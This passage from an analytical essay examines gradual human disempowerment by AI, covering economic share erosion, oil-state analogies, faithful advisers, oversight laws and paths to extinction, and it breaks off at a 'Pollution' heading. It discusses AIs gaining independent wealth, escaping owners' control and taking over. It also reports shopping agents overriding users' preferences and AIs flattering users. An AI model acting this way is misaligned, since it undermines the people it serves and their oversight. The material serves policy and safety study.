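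One reply in the discussion that followed was that companies also face competitive pressure, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead. AIs might do the same. Another was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they were already missing out on some of the largest new fortunes. Davidson's supporters answered that such legal restrictions hold back AIs at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the few people allowed to invest. That seems right, but it would not help everyone else.

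### How English landowners lost their place

Owners have lost economic standing before, even when nobody confiscated their property. Duvenaud told Wiblin that English aristocrats held the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. They could see industrialization happening and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer even in absolute terms, while the country as a whole became much richer.

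Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* explains how the same thing could happen to people who own everything at the start of the AI economy. Industrialization created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which earned more than farmland and could expand much faster. A landowner who sold some fields to invest would have struggled to buy a share of everything new, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which grew out of a single mill or mine without much outside money.

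Landowners also knew too little to charge the full value of what they had. If a manufacturer wanted a site by a river, the landowner knew what the land would earn growing wheat but not what it would earn as the site of a cotton mill. He might have asked for a little more than a farmer would pay, and the manufacturer would have kept the rest of the gain. Landowners who did buy shares were also at a disadvantage, because they didn't understand the business and its managers did. Millidge expects AIs to have the same advantages over human investors, and to be faster than any human managers and better at working together.

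Even if the original owners lose only 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, they have about 6% left after four. Millidge thinks established owners have probably received less than half of new value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today.

He does not expect people to become poor. A minor heir with a country house and modern medicine probably lives better than a powerful lord did a few centuries ago, and people might likewise enjoy extraordinary wealth while their share of the total shrank towards zero. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from this history, since the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that these are just the heirs we notice, because many noble families lost their land to revolutions and land reforms, and their descendants don't appear among today's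 aristocrats.

A larger problem with the comparison is that the industrialists could own their mills, while AIs can't own property under present law. Millidge's argument depends on AIs that act for themselves and keep what they earn, and he admits that companies have little economic reason to build them. He expects them to appear anyway, through mistakes, malice or a gradual loosening of control. One commenter pointed out that if some share of the machines remained faithful, it would be as if the same share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the landed aristocracy.

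People could be worse off than the landowners in other ways. A lord who lost his fortune could send his son into the law or marry him to a manufacturer's daughter. If people whose work was worth nothing lost their property, they could not earn a living or marry into the machines' wealth.

### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Suppose people own 90% of all capital and independent machines own the other 10%. People's capital grows at 5% a year and the machines' at 10%, both compounded continuously. After *t* years,

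people's share = 0.9e^(0.05*t*) / (0.9e^(0.05*t*) + 0.1e^(0.10*t*))

| Years | People's wealth, compared with the start | People's share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 25 | 3.5 times | 72% |
| 50 | 12 times | 42% |
| 100 | 148 times | 6% |

People lose their majority share of capital after about 44 years, in an ordinary year when they are 5% richer than the year before. This happens without any machine stealing anything or breaking a contract. If capital buys influence over companies, elections and newspapers, people then have less influence than the machines, and their share keeps shrinking each year.

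The result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. Turner expected a gap because superintelligent AIs would presumably manage capital better than people. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that assumes everyone has an equally good AI adviser and so earns the same return. People would then keep their 90% indefinitely, but today's inequality among them would also last forever.

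Even if people and machines earned equal returns, people's share of capital would shrink if they lived on theirs. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year, but people spend 2% of their capital each year while the machines reinvest everything. People's share would fall from 90% to 77% in 50 years and to 14% in 200. A yearly tax on the machines' capital could stop the decline, but only if a government was able and willing to collect it.

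### Property depends on the state

Ownership and government support both depend on the state, so the two protections could fail together. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters to argue that in democracies even the very rich rely on the state's impersonal courts and officials to defend their property, rather than defending it themselves. A share certificate is worth something because a court will enforce it and, if necessary, the police will enforce the court's decision.

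Kulveit and Davidson disagree about how much more people would depend on the state once they stop working. In reply to Davidson's notes, Kulveit argued that people in Britain or the United States think of property rights as very stable but forget that the state has to uphold them, and that a humanity living entirely on property and taxes would depend on the state more heavily. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state completely. Both can be right, because people who no longer work would suffer more if the state failed to protect their income. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, as another participant pointed out, but a pensioner who loses her pension might starve.

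Davidson suggests a way to make people depend less on the government's annual decisions. The state would tax AI and give everybody a sum of money, which they would have to invest. They could spend the returns but never the original sum, so they would have an income without further payments from the state. This resembles the trusts that Albus proposed in the 1980s. Davidson's scheme would protect people from a parliament that forgot to renew a benefit or quietly cut it, but not from a state that decided to take the investments back.

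In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that under plausible conditions a government could use taxes that do not distort the economy to compensate those who lose out, even if machines come to dominate human labor. Compensation would then depend on whether the government wanted to provide it.

### What oil states show

Governments funded by oil are the nearest thing to evidence, because they can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Moravec saw contented citizens with secure incomes and thought that only poorer neighbors threatened these countries' stability. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, argue that in such rentier states people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

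*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter on the same comparison, describes a dictator who hires foreign contractors to pump oil, sells it, and pays security forces to keep him in office. He has little reason to educate the population or respect its rights. The letter warns that the owners of AI could have similar incentives if few people had access to the most valuable systems, particularly in less democratic countries.

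Studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may already have differed from the rest in other ways. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross later re-examined the evidence and found that oil had held back democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger to democracy comes from income that goes directly to the government, as it would if the state owned the AI industry or taxed it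 heavily.

Much also seems to depend on the government a country has before the money arrives. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s, and its ruling family has become very rich while much of the population has stayed poor. Norway's record gives some hope to democracies now building AI. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example does not show that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed them.

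The Gulf states complicate both sides' arguments. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers outnumber citizens and do most of the work in private companies. These workers have few rights, while citizens enjoy the benefits that impressed Moravec. Citizens are therefore better protected than the workers the economy relies on, even though it could largely do without the citizens' work. That counts against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people are safe mainly because institutions need them. But Gulf rulers still need citizens as officials, soldiers and political supporters, and Moravec himself traced the rulers' generosity to a tradition of tribal sharing, which machines would have only if their makers managed to give it to them.

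Living comfortably also gives Gulf citizens little power to protect their standard of living. Kuwait had one of the region's strongest elected parliaments until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Moravec expected people to protect their pensions by voting. Kuwaitis have kept their benefits, but for now they have no parliamentary elections in which to defend them.

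Every oil state still depends heavily on people. Each one sells its oil to economies that run on human work, and some rely on foreign allies. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, armies from other countries drove the Iraqis out. If every major state came to depend on machines, people would have no outside power to appeal to. The record of oil states therefore supports the modest claim that a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to share power with them. It is weak evidence about whether such a government would let them starve, since many rulers have found it cheaper to keep people comfortable.

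### Rule by the few who own the machines

The dictator in the oil comparison is a person who does very well, so some writers think AI would take power from most people and give it to a few. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse in their 2025 essay series of the same name. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect states and companies to lose their incentive to care about people whose work they no longer need. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago expected the outcome to be locked in within one to five years of such AI becoming widely available. He also told the podcast Limitless that losing this incentive does not guarantee neglect. People with power could still choose to be generous, as some oil rulers have been.

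Davidson thinks AI is much more likely to leave a small group in power than to disempower everyone. He doubts that the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the largest AI companies would lose control if AI reliably does what its operators want. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders of the danger, and the leaders would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

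He sees two ways for power to end up with a few people. Markets might take their course while the owners do nothing to stop it, or a small group might deliberately use AI to seize the state. Davidson finds such AI-enabled coups more worrying because they would concentrate power further. Cohen (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, thinks that some technology billionaires are already remaking public institutions to suit themselves. Cohen sees their pursuit of human-level AI as part of an attempt to decide humanity's future alone.

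Rule by owners differs from machine rule because an owner can still change the machines' instructions, and might be persuaded, frightened or overthrown. Under machine rule, nobody could change the instructions, or changing them would make no difference. A family living on state payments might not notice which kind of rule it lived under.

The first could also turn into the second. Kulveit doubts that the people at the top of a large institution really control it, and thinks they often serve it instead. His example is HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from offices that collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. The king once had much say over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects in his name, but he no longer decides what it charges or where the money goes. An owner who received the profits of a machine economy without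 understanding it might end up in the same position.

British kings, however, gave up power under threat rather than through inattention. One reader pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II deposed, and that the French Revolution gave later kings a good reason to give way peacefully. On this reading, the monarchy is a better model for a takeover than for a gradual handover. Another reader added that the French court read Voltaire because he was wittier than anyone who defended it. Owners with AI, by contrast, could generate equally entertaining arguments for keeping their power.

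Kulveit's argument also depends on whom the machines obey. If a government's AI serves the president personally, the president becomes a dictator, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that none of them can influence. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. They might, but they would have to agree on new goals, and each would have some reason to fear the others' proposals.

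Owners could also give up control knowingly. A participant who sided with Kulveit imagined someone accepting a bargain that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Anyone who refused would risk losing to rivals who had accepted. Davidson replied that the owner could instead hand control to an AI that represented his interests. This would work only if such an AI competed as well as one that pursued its own ends.

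Most people's lives would then depend on the goodwill of a few. In an economy a thousand times today's size, a single owner who received 1% of world income could support everyone on Earth with less than half of that income, provided the other owners allowed it. One participant agreed that a small part of such fortunes would keep humanity alive, but feared that owners would prefer to spend the money on something else. An owner might choose simulations of humanity's finest moments, or a new race of AIs modeled on the best of us.

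The two dangers also call for different remedies, which can conflict. Spreading ownership of AI more widely would make it harder for any one person to rule, and would leave more people able to pay to support everyone else. But it would also create more rivals, and none of them could safely slow the handover to machines unless they all agreed to.

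## Would faithful machines and legal limits keep people in control?

The owners of a machine economy can choose whether to share its wealth only while the machines obey them. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if every AI system did what its user wanted, people could still lose control of their future, and would need new laws and institutions to keep it. Their critics think faithful machines would remove most of the danger.

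### The case that faithful machines are enough

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the problem would not be existential if each AI faithfully served a particular person, because people would ask for advice. Before a hospital board handed the hospital over to machines, its members could ask their own AI systems whether they would still be able to change their minds in ten years. If the answer was no, they would choose something else. Self-interest would be enough to motivate them, since directors, shareholders and ministers generally want to keep their power. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that such people would have wise, honest advisers and never consult them.

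Owners could also leave every business decision to machines without losing control, because in his view control depends on who gets to spend the profits. If some organizations escaped human control anyway, AI advisers would make this obvious, and everyone else could sue them. Even if these organizations kept what they held, they would probably have only part of the world's resources.

Davidson adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun and will have better AI to help them. He hopes a few leaders could make a deal because he thinks they face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player gains by cheating the other, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Over many rounds, each can punish the other for cheating, so cooperation can last.

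Greenblatt claims only that some people would keep power. He does not think the typical person should find his argument reassuring, because a small group might end up with most of that power.

### Advisers in a race that nobody chose

A participant who sided with the paper replied with a story about two teams of people and AIs. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, but only if its people are certain to stay in charge. Only the stronger team survives. The participant expected Team A to survive and its people to lose control, even though both AIs did what their users asked.

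Greenblatt answered that B's people could ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible. The AI could compete exactly as A's does while setting aside a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive, and B would win almost half the time. He accepted that B would do worse if it first had to make its AI faithful. Suppose B is equally likely to start at any point from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month on safety. B wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's people win and keep control one time in six. But Greenblatt thinks B would need to do this safety work only once, and he would blame the failures on misaligned AI rather than on a gradual handover.

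The participant thought keeping people in charge would weaken an organization repeatedly. Once machines can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits days for its people to decide will keep falling behind. If human control makes B 10% weaker just once, B remains nine-tenths as strong as A. If it makes B 2% weaker every year, B is about a third as strong as A after 50 years and an eighth as strong after 100.

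Faithful advisers might also be bad at making peace with one another. Duvenaud imagines local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make threats that their own side can't withdraw. A government with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and he is not certain which.

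Kulveit's main worry is that companies and states would have better AI advisers than individuals. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but they are human, and she can sometimes outsmart them. In future her cheap AI might face one that uses a thousand times as much computing power on the case. A company's AIs could also share information and follow one plan, while its customers' AIs would serve thousands of people who want different things. Kulveit thinks that personal AI would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state designed to keep its citizens powerful.

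Kulveit shares Duvenaud's worry that states will restrict their citizens' AI advisers. He imagines a citizen asking an AI whether she is losing her influence. It politely confirms that she is and that only a massive reform of government would help, but says it can't assist with anything that might destabilize the government. It then offers her mental health advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, he objects to the assumption that the most capable AI will belong to "you, personally", because the smarter an AI is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government made it and decided whom it serves.

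Davidson also tried to make the strongest version of the paper's argument. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt AI for particular customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so firms sell it to them. People who insist on honest AI tend to distrust the whole AI industry, start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but the machines in it are not fully faithful.

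Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence and that honest advisers would help, but they disagree about whether the most powerful people would keep control. Greenblatt and Davidson think powerful people's desire to stay powerful is enough to keep some humans in control. Kulveit and Duvenaud think that leaders who insist on control may lose to rivals who don't, unless they all agree to keep it. If machines really are faithful, Greenblatt's argument is stronger on this narrow point, because a machine can pursue its owner's interests without waiting for the owner to approve each step. But his argument offers little to people who own nothing, because good advice is of limited use without something to bargain with.

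### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates, which would act for people at machine speed instead of only advising them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three. On each turn they could act alone or use an AI, which served as an adviser, a coach or a delegate, depending on the game. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own. But people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, and the results fell back toward what people achieved alone. Delegates did better because nobody filtered their proposals, although the evidence that individual players gained was only suggestive. In this game, human review reduced the gains from using AI, as the story of the two teams assumes. In a hospital, where an AI's proposal may be wrong in ways that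 no score reveals, review might be worth that loss.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without asking them to approve any deal. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it secretly gave about half the people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. It sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

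People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a worse agent with tougher instructions. This was a small pilot among volunteers at an AI company, but it supports Kulveit's worry about unequal advisers and suggests that people with worse advisers might not complain.

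*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, giving everybody a basic agent and using credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work when one person sells a bicycle to another, but someone who sues a large company can't choose a weaker opponent. The paper also points out that personal agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users, so agents might narrow some existing inequalities.

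A delegate also has to be loyal. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports 325,000 shopping experiments with 13 models. The agents inferred how wealthy their users were and changed their recommendations accordingly, though nobody had told them to. In most cases they overrode wealthier users' preferences and steered them toward more expensive products.

Delegates could also take part in politics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that agents that know their users' views could attend public consultations for them, so that lawmakers would not have to guess from occasional elections what people want. The paper does not propose replacing human participation entirely. Another proposal would have the government give every citizen an equally powerful delegate and let the delegates debate in something like a giant parliament. A skeptic asked who would stop the government from making the delegates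 loyal to its laws first and then rewriting the laws. He also asked what a delegate could do for a worker if robots were better at everything, since the worker would have nothing to offer in return.

### Measuring human influence

People can't defend their influence if they don't know they are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy AI produces, the share of major company decisions it makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers some such figures.

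Such figures show how much people use AI, which may have little to do with how much power they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code and are pleased with the result. Someone with a remote control for the whole universe, on the other hand, would not have much power if she didn't know what the buttons did. The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do and whether they can get the result they had in mind. A pianist can do both, while a person who types requests into an image generator mostly picks from what comes out.

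*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical index for a single person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified form,

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can now expect to achieve

with both amounts judged by the goals the person had at the start. Suppose a retired surgeon could have earned 4% a year by managing her own savings, and earns 6% by following an AI's advice. The index is −2, so she has gained. Meanwhile she may have forgotten how to invest, and if she dropped the adviser she might earn only 1%. The index subtracts the benefit of good advice from the harm of dependence, so a good adviser can hide a growing loss. A useful dashboard would report the two separately. The index also leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what she wants.

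*The AI Power Disparity Index* applies the idea to the companies, governments and other groups that shape AI. It cites the influence of earlier indices, such as the one competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Such an index could show one company gaining power relative to the others, but it might not change if all of them handed their decisions to machines.

Any measure of decline also needs a starting point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' framework depends on an estimate of how well institutions serve people now, and that remedies may fail if this estimate is wrong. If a council had already ignored its residents for years, its responsiveness would show no decline when it adopted AI. Fujimoto and Benz also note that people might not notice a series of small losses until they had already given up authority,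 which weakens Davidson's case for waiting.

### Required decisions and deliberate friction

A law can reserve some decisions for people. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.

On the nine-member committee with three AI members, the AIs need only two of the six people to pass a proposal. A rule requiring at least four of the people to vote for any proposal would prevent this. But the AIs could still block a proposal that four of the people want, because it would get only four of the five votes it needs. To protect people fully, the rule would also have to stop the AIs from blocking what most of the people support, and then the AIs' votes would hardly matter.

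Human votes don't help much if people approve whatever they see, as tired reviewers often do. Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the paper on approval fatigue, argues for "strategic friction" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. She wants developers and employers to build in pauses at preset steps, where a person has to think, although technology companies usually try to remove every obstacle from their products. For example, a hospital's AI system might pause before closing a ward and show its recommendation only after the director had written down her own view.

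Too many pauses would bring back approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy Agents* describes one way to avoid this. The company's coding tool can show its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. Users can then focus on the strategy, where they most want a say, but they have to trust the agent to carry out what they approved.

A reader of the post on measuring disempowerment pointed out that the test Mitchell and colleagues suggest, planting errors, would miss failures caused by the institution itself. A doctor might spot an error and stay silent because she would be liable if she overruled the machine and turned out to be wrong. Friction also slows work, so a company has a reason to remove it as soon as a competitor does.

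### Taxes and limits on ownership

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing income from AI at progressive rates, partly to support people and partly to keep them in important work. Funding this work may do more for human influence than paying pensions, because it preserves skills and bargaining power that a pension can't replace. A hospital could use the money to employ planners who know how to run it without AI.

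But the subsidy would have to grow as machines got cheaper. If a human planner costs $100 an hour and a machine costs $90, a $10 subsidy closes the gap. Once the machine costs $1, the subsidy has to be $99, and voters might question paying so much for slower work.

A ban on ownership by AIs would prevent them from outbidding people to own land. Every profit would legally belong to a person, directly or through a company. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AIs keep what they earn, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible for him and never check its work. Companies that use AI also have a reason to oppose AI rights, which would make it more expensive.

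The ban would be easy to get around because companies can already own property, and an AI could run a company whose human shareholders collected dividends and approved everything it proposed. A stronger rule would require named people to understand and direct what their company does, but a regulator would then have to check whether they did.

### Constitutions for AI systems

The documents that companies use to shape their models' values could also protect people's power. Machines that replace soldiers and officials could refuse, as people can, to help a ruler seize power. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has usually required.

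This remedy would not require a regulator in every office, and it might restore some of the protection that human soldiers gave. But the company that writes a model's constitution can change it, and a government could commission a model without one. A model with a constitution would also have to judge which uses of power were legitimate, and a mistake could stop a lawful government from acting or a peaceful movement from organizing.

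A rule against illegitimate power also helps much less against a handover than against a coup. A hospital board that lets an AI system decide one more kind of spending is using its lawful authority, and so is a minister who takes an AI's advice. A model's constitution could instead require it to help users stay able to manage without it, for instance by explaining its work or suggesting that the hospital plan without it once a year. However, customers who found this annoying could switch to a model that didn't do it.

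### Why limits may be only stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Limits reduce what AI can produce, and the larger the loss, the more people gain by evading them. Suppose the law makes a trucking company use human dispatchers, whose wages make up $10 of the $100 cost of a delivery. A company that secretly uses a machine instead saves 10%. If automation cuts the other $90 to $10, evading the law saves half the cost of a delivery, although the law and the dispatchers' wages haven't changed.

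A country that is alone in adopting limits faces the same problem on a larger scale. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 10% a year while limits hold the other to 7%, the second will be half the size of the first after 25 years. The slower country's companies might move abroad, and its army would have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the most powerful economies belong to states whose people have the least influence.

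A group can fall behind without disappearing. Greenblatt asked why both of the imaginary teams couldn't survive, and many small countries live safely beside much larger ones. But those countries rely on allies and on their neighbors' restraint, and a world of competing machine economies might offer less of either.

Limits could still give people time to work out something more lasting, such as an agreement between countries or better ways to steer institutions that no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a convincing account of how very capable AI could run much of society while people kept real influence over it.

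### Laws and drafts in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest law on human control, but its main provisions do not apply yet. The AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that a person can oversee them, override their decisions and stop them. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but on June 29 the EU adopted a delay (Pala (2026), *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and systems built into products have until August 2028. The stand-alone group includes AI used in critical infrastructure, education and migration, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and bought itself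 time.

Even in full force, the act would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the total power people hand over. For example, it covers a system that ranks emergency patients but might not cover one that divides a hospital's budget. Its labeling rule, which was due to start in August 2026, apparently exempts text that a person has reviewed or edited, so publishers have a reason to get someone to skim every article.

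An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, limits the decisions that machines can make alone about individuals, such as refusing a loan. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court considered who decides in practice, which most rules about human approval don't do.

In the United States, some states have passed narrow laws. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. In October 2025, its governor vetoed a broader bill that would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers. Idaho and Utah have barred legal personhood for AI, which makes it harder for a machine to own property there. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI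 from owning property or serving as a company officer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy. China's Supreme People's Court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but may not decide cases. Neither rule specifies how much a person must do for a decision to really be theirs.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of agreement between rivals. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A US defense law passed the next month makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter 2023 bill, which would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch them without meaningful human control,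 did not pass. The Biden-Xi statement is not a treaty and provides no inspections. It also concerns a decision that neither government wanted to hand to AI, whereas a country that kept people in charge of its factories, offices and ordinary weapons would continually give up an advantage.

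## How loss of control could lead to extinction, and how likely that is

If a country gave up human control because of its cost, its people could still live for a long time under the machines that replaced them. The step from losing control to extinction therefore needs its own argument, and it has less support than any other step in the case against machine rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue briefly that the loss would be global and permanent, that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish, and that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a general lack of step-by-step accounts of how today's AI could come to threaten humanity.

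### What an extinction argument has to explain

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild enough of civilization for a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they can't influence civilization's direction or regain the means to do so. This last outcome includes survival as well-kept dependants.

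Evidence that a disaster could kill most people does not show that it could kill everyone. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million, scattered over several continents, and some of them would already know how to live without much electricity or trade. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why the harm would reach the last of them, why nobody would stop it, and why the survivors could not adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same standard to claims that the harm would be permanent, because a society's failure to recover within fifty years shows only that recovery is slow.

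Machines that seized power might kill people on purpose, but people could also die out without anyone intending it. Writers on the subject mention several ways extinction could happen, some of which require much more to go wrong than others.

### Competition for land and energy

Duvenaud expects a long period of abundance that ends when some basic resource runs short. Energy gives a rough idea of how long it might last. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts from the Sun. The number of times energy use could double before it matched all that sunlight is

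log₂(173,000 / 20) ≈ 13

At 3% annual growth, energy use doubles about every 23 years, so 13 doublings take about 300 years. If machines built more machines so fast that energy use doubled every two years, the same 13 doublings would take 26 years.

People would feel the shortage sooner than that. Farms cover about a third of the world's land, and machines would have to cover them to collect all the sunlight. Heat could be a problem even earlier, since nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly move around heat that sunlight would have produced anyway, but nuclear power adds new heat. After nine doublings, a nuclear-powered economy would use about 10,000 terawatts and warm the planet roughly as strongly as five successive doublings of the carbon dioxide in the air. This would take 18 years at the fast rate and about 210 at the slow one.

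This would end in extinction only if growth continued almost to the physical limit and nobody set aside enough resources for people to live on. The amount needed is small. Humanity now uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farmland is a much larger requirement, but most of it supports livestock, so people could be fed with far less.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers a harsher case, where hostile AIs have already taken all power. He argues that their industrial expansion would kill everybody if they had no reason to prevent it, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking living things apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so even a slight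 wish to keep people alive could be enough. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they would have such a wish, either because it was left over from training or because other civilizations that cared about people would reward them for it. One reader put the chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that training good enough to make an AI really care about people would probably have prevented the takeover.

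Greenblatt allows for exceptions, including an industrial race among many AIs that can't coordinate. Any AI that spares people in such a race may lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. Gradual disempowerment is roughly this kind of race, so people could die even if most of the machines, or their owners, would rather keep them alive. An enforceable rule that reserved some land and energy for people would prevent this, as would property rights for as long as somebody upheld them.

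Expansion into space would raise the limit. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for another 31 doublings. These would take about 730 years at 3% growth, or 62 years at one doubling every two years. Beyond the solar system, growth would have to slow down, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time.

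Being able to expand into space would weaken the motive for crowding people off the Earth, but it would leave open Duvenaud's question of who could make a promise on behalf of every machine and owner. The first mines, factories and launch sites would have to be on Earth, so pressure on land might be worst just before expanding into space became cheap.

### Neglect of the systems that feed people

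Even if machines took nothing from people, they might also stop supplying them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy designed around machines could let the supply chains that people depend on decay. The first sign would be rising prices for goods that take a lot of resources to make, while entertainment stayed cheap. The trucking company that stopped serving village shops had a sound business reason. If every carrier did the same, the villages would run out of medicine, fertilizer and tractor parts, even though no one had decided to starve the villagers.

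Cities could not survive such neglect for long. But hundreds of millions of people still grow at least some of their own food, and they would still have their land. People farmed for thousands of years without electricity. Neglect alone might therefore kill billions and still fall well short of extinction, unless something else took or ruined the farmland. Local food stocks and people who could still run a waterworks by hand would reduce the deaths.

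The damage would depend on how many systems failed together. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that spread from failures with a common cause. In the first kind, a power cut can knock out the telephones, which delays repair crews and prolongs the power cut. In the second, one fault affects many systems at once. Suppose a city's power, water and food supplies each have a backup that fails one time in ten. If the backups fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same AI model and the fault is in the model, they fail together one time in ten, as if the city had only one backup.

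Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In the decisive type, which is the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, one overwhelming event ends everything. In the accumulative type, smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't repair. In her accumulative scenario, set in 2040, faked evidence has made public debate almost impossible, criminals have linked household devices into networks that attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, a health ministry can't do much about an epidemic if nobody believes what it says.

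Kasirzadeh's theory would explain how a prosperous period could end abruptly, and why each harm might seem manageable when examined separately. But societies also build up defenses. She allows for partial recoveries, so for her theory to hold, the damage would have to exceed them everywhere, including in countries that adopted AI slowly. Extinction would require more than the collapse she describes, because even the people who depended least on the collapsed systems would have to die.

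### Pollution

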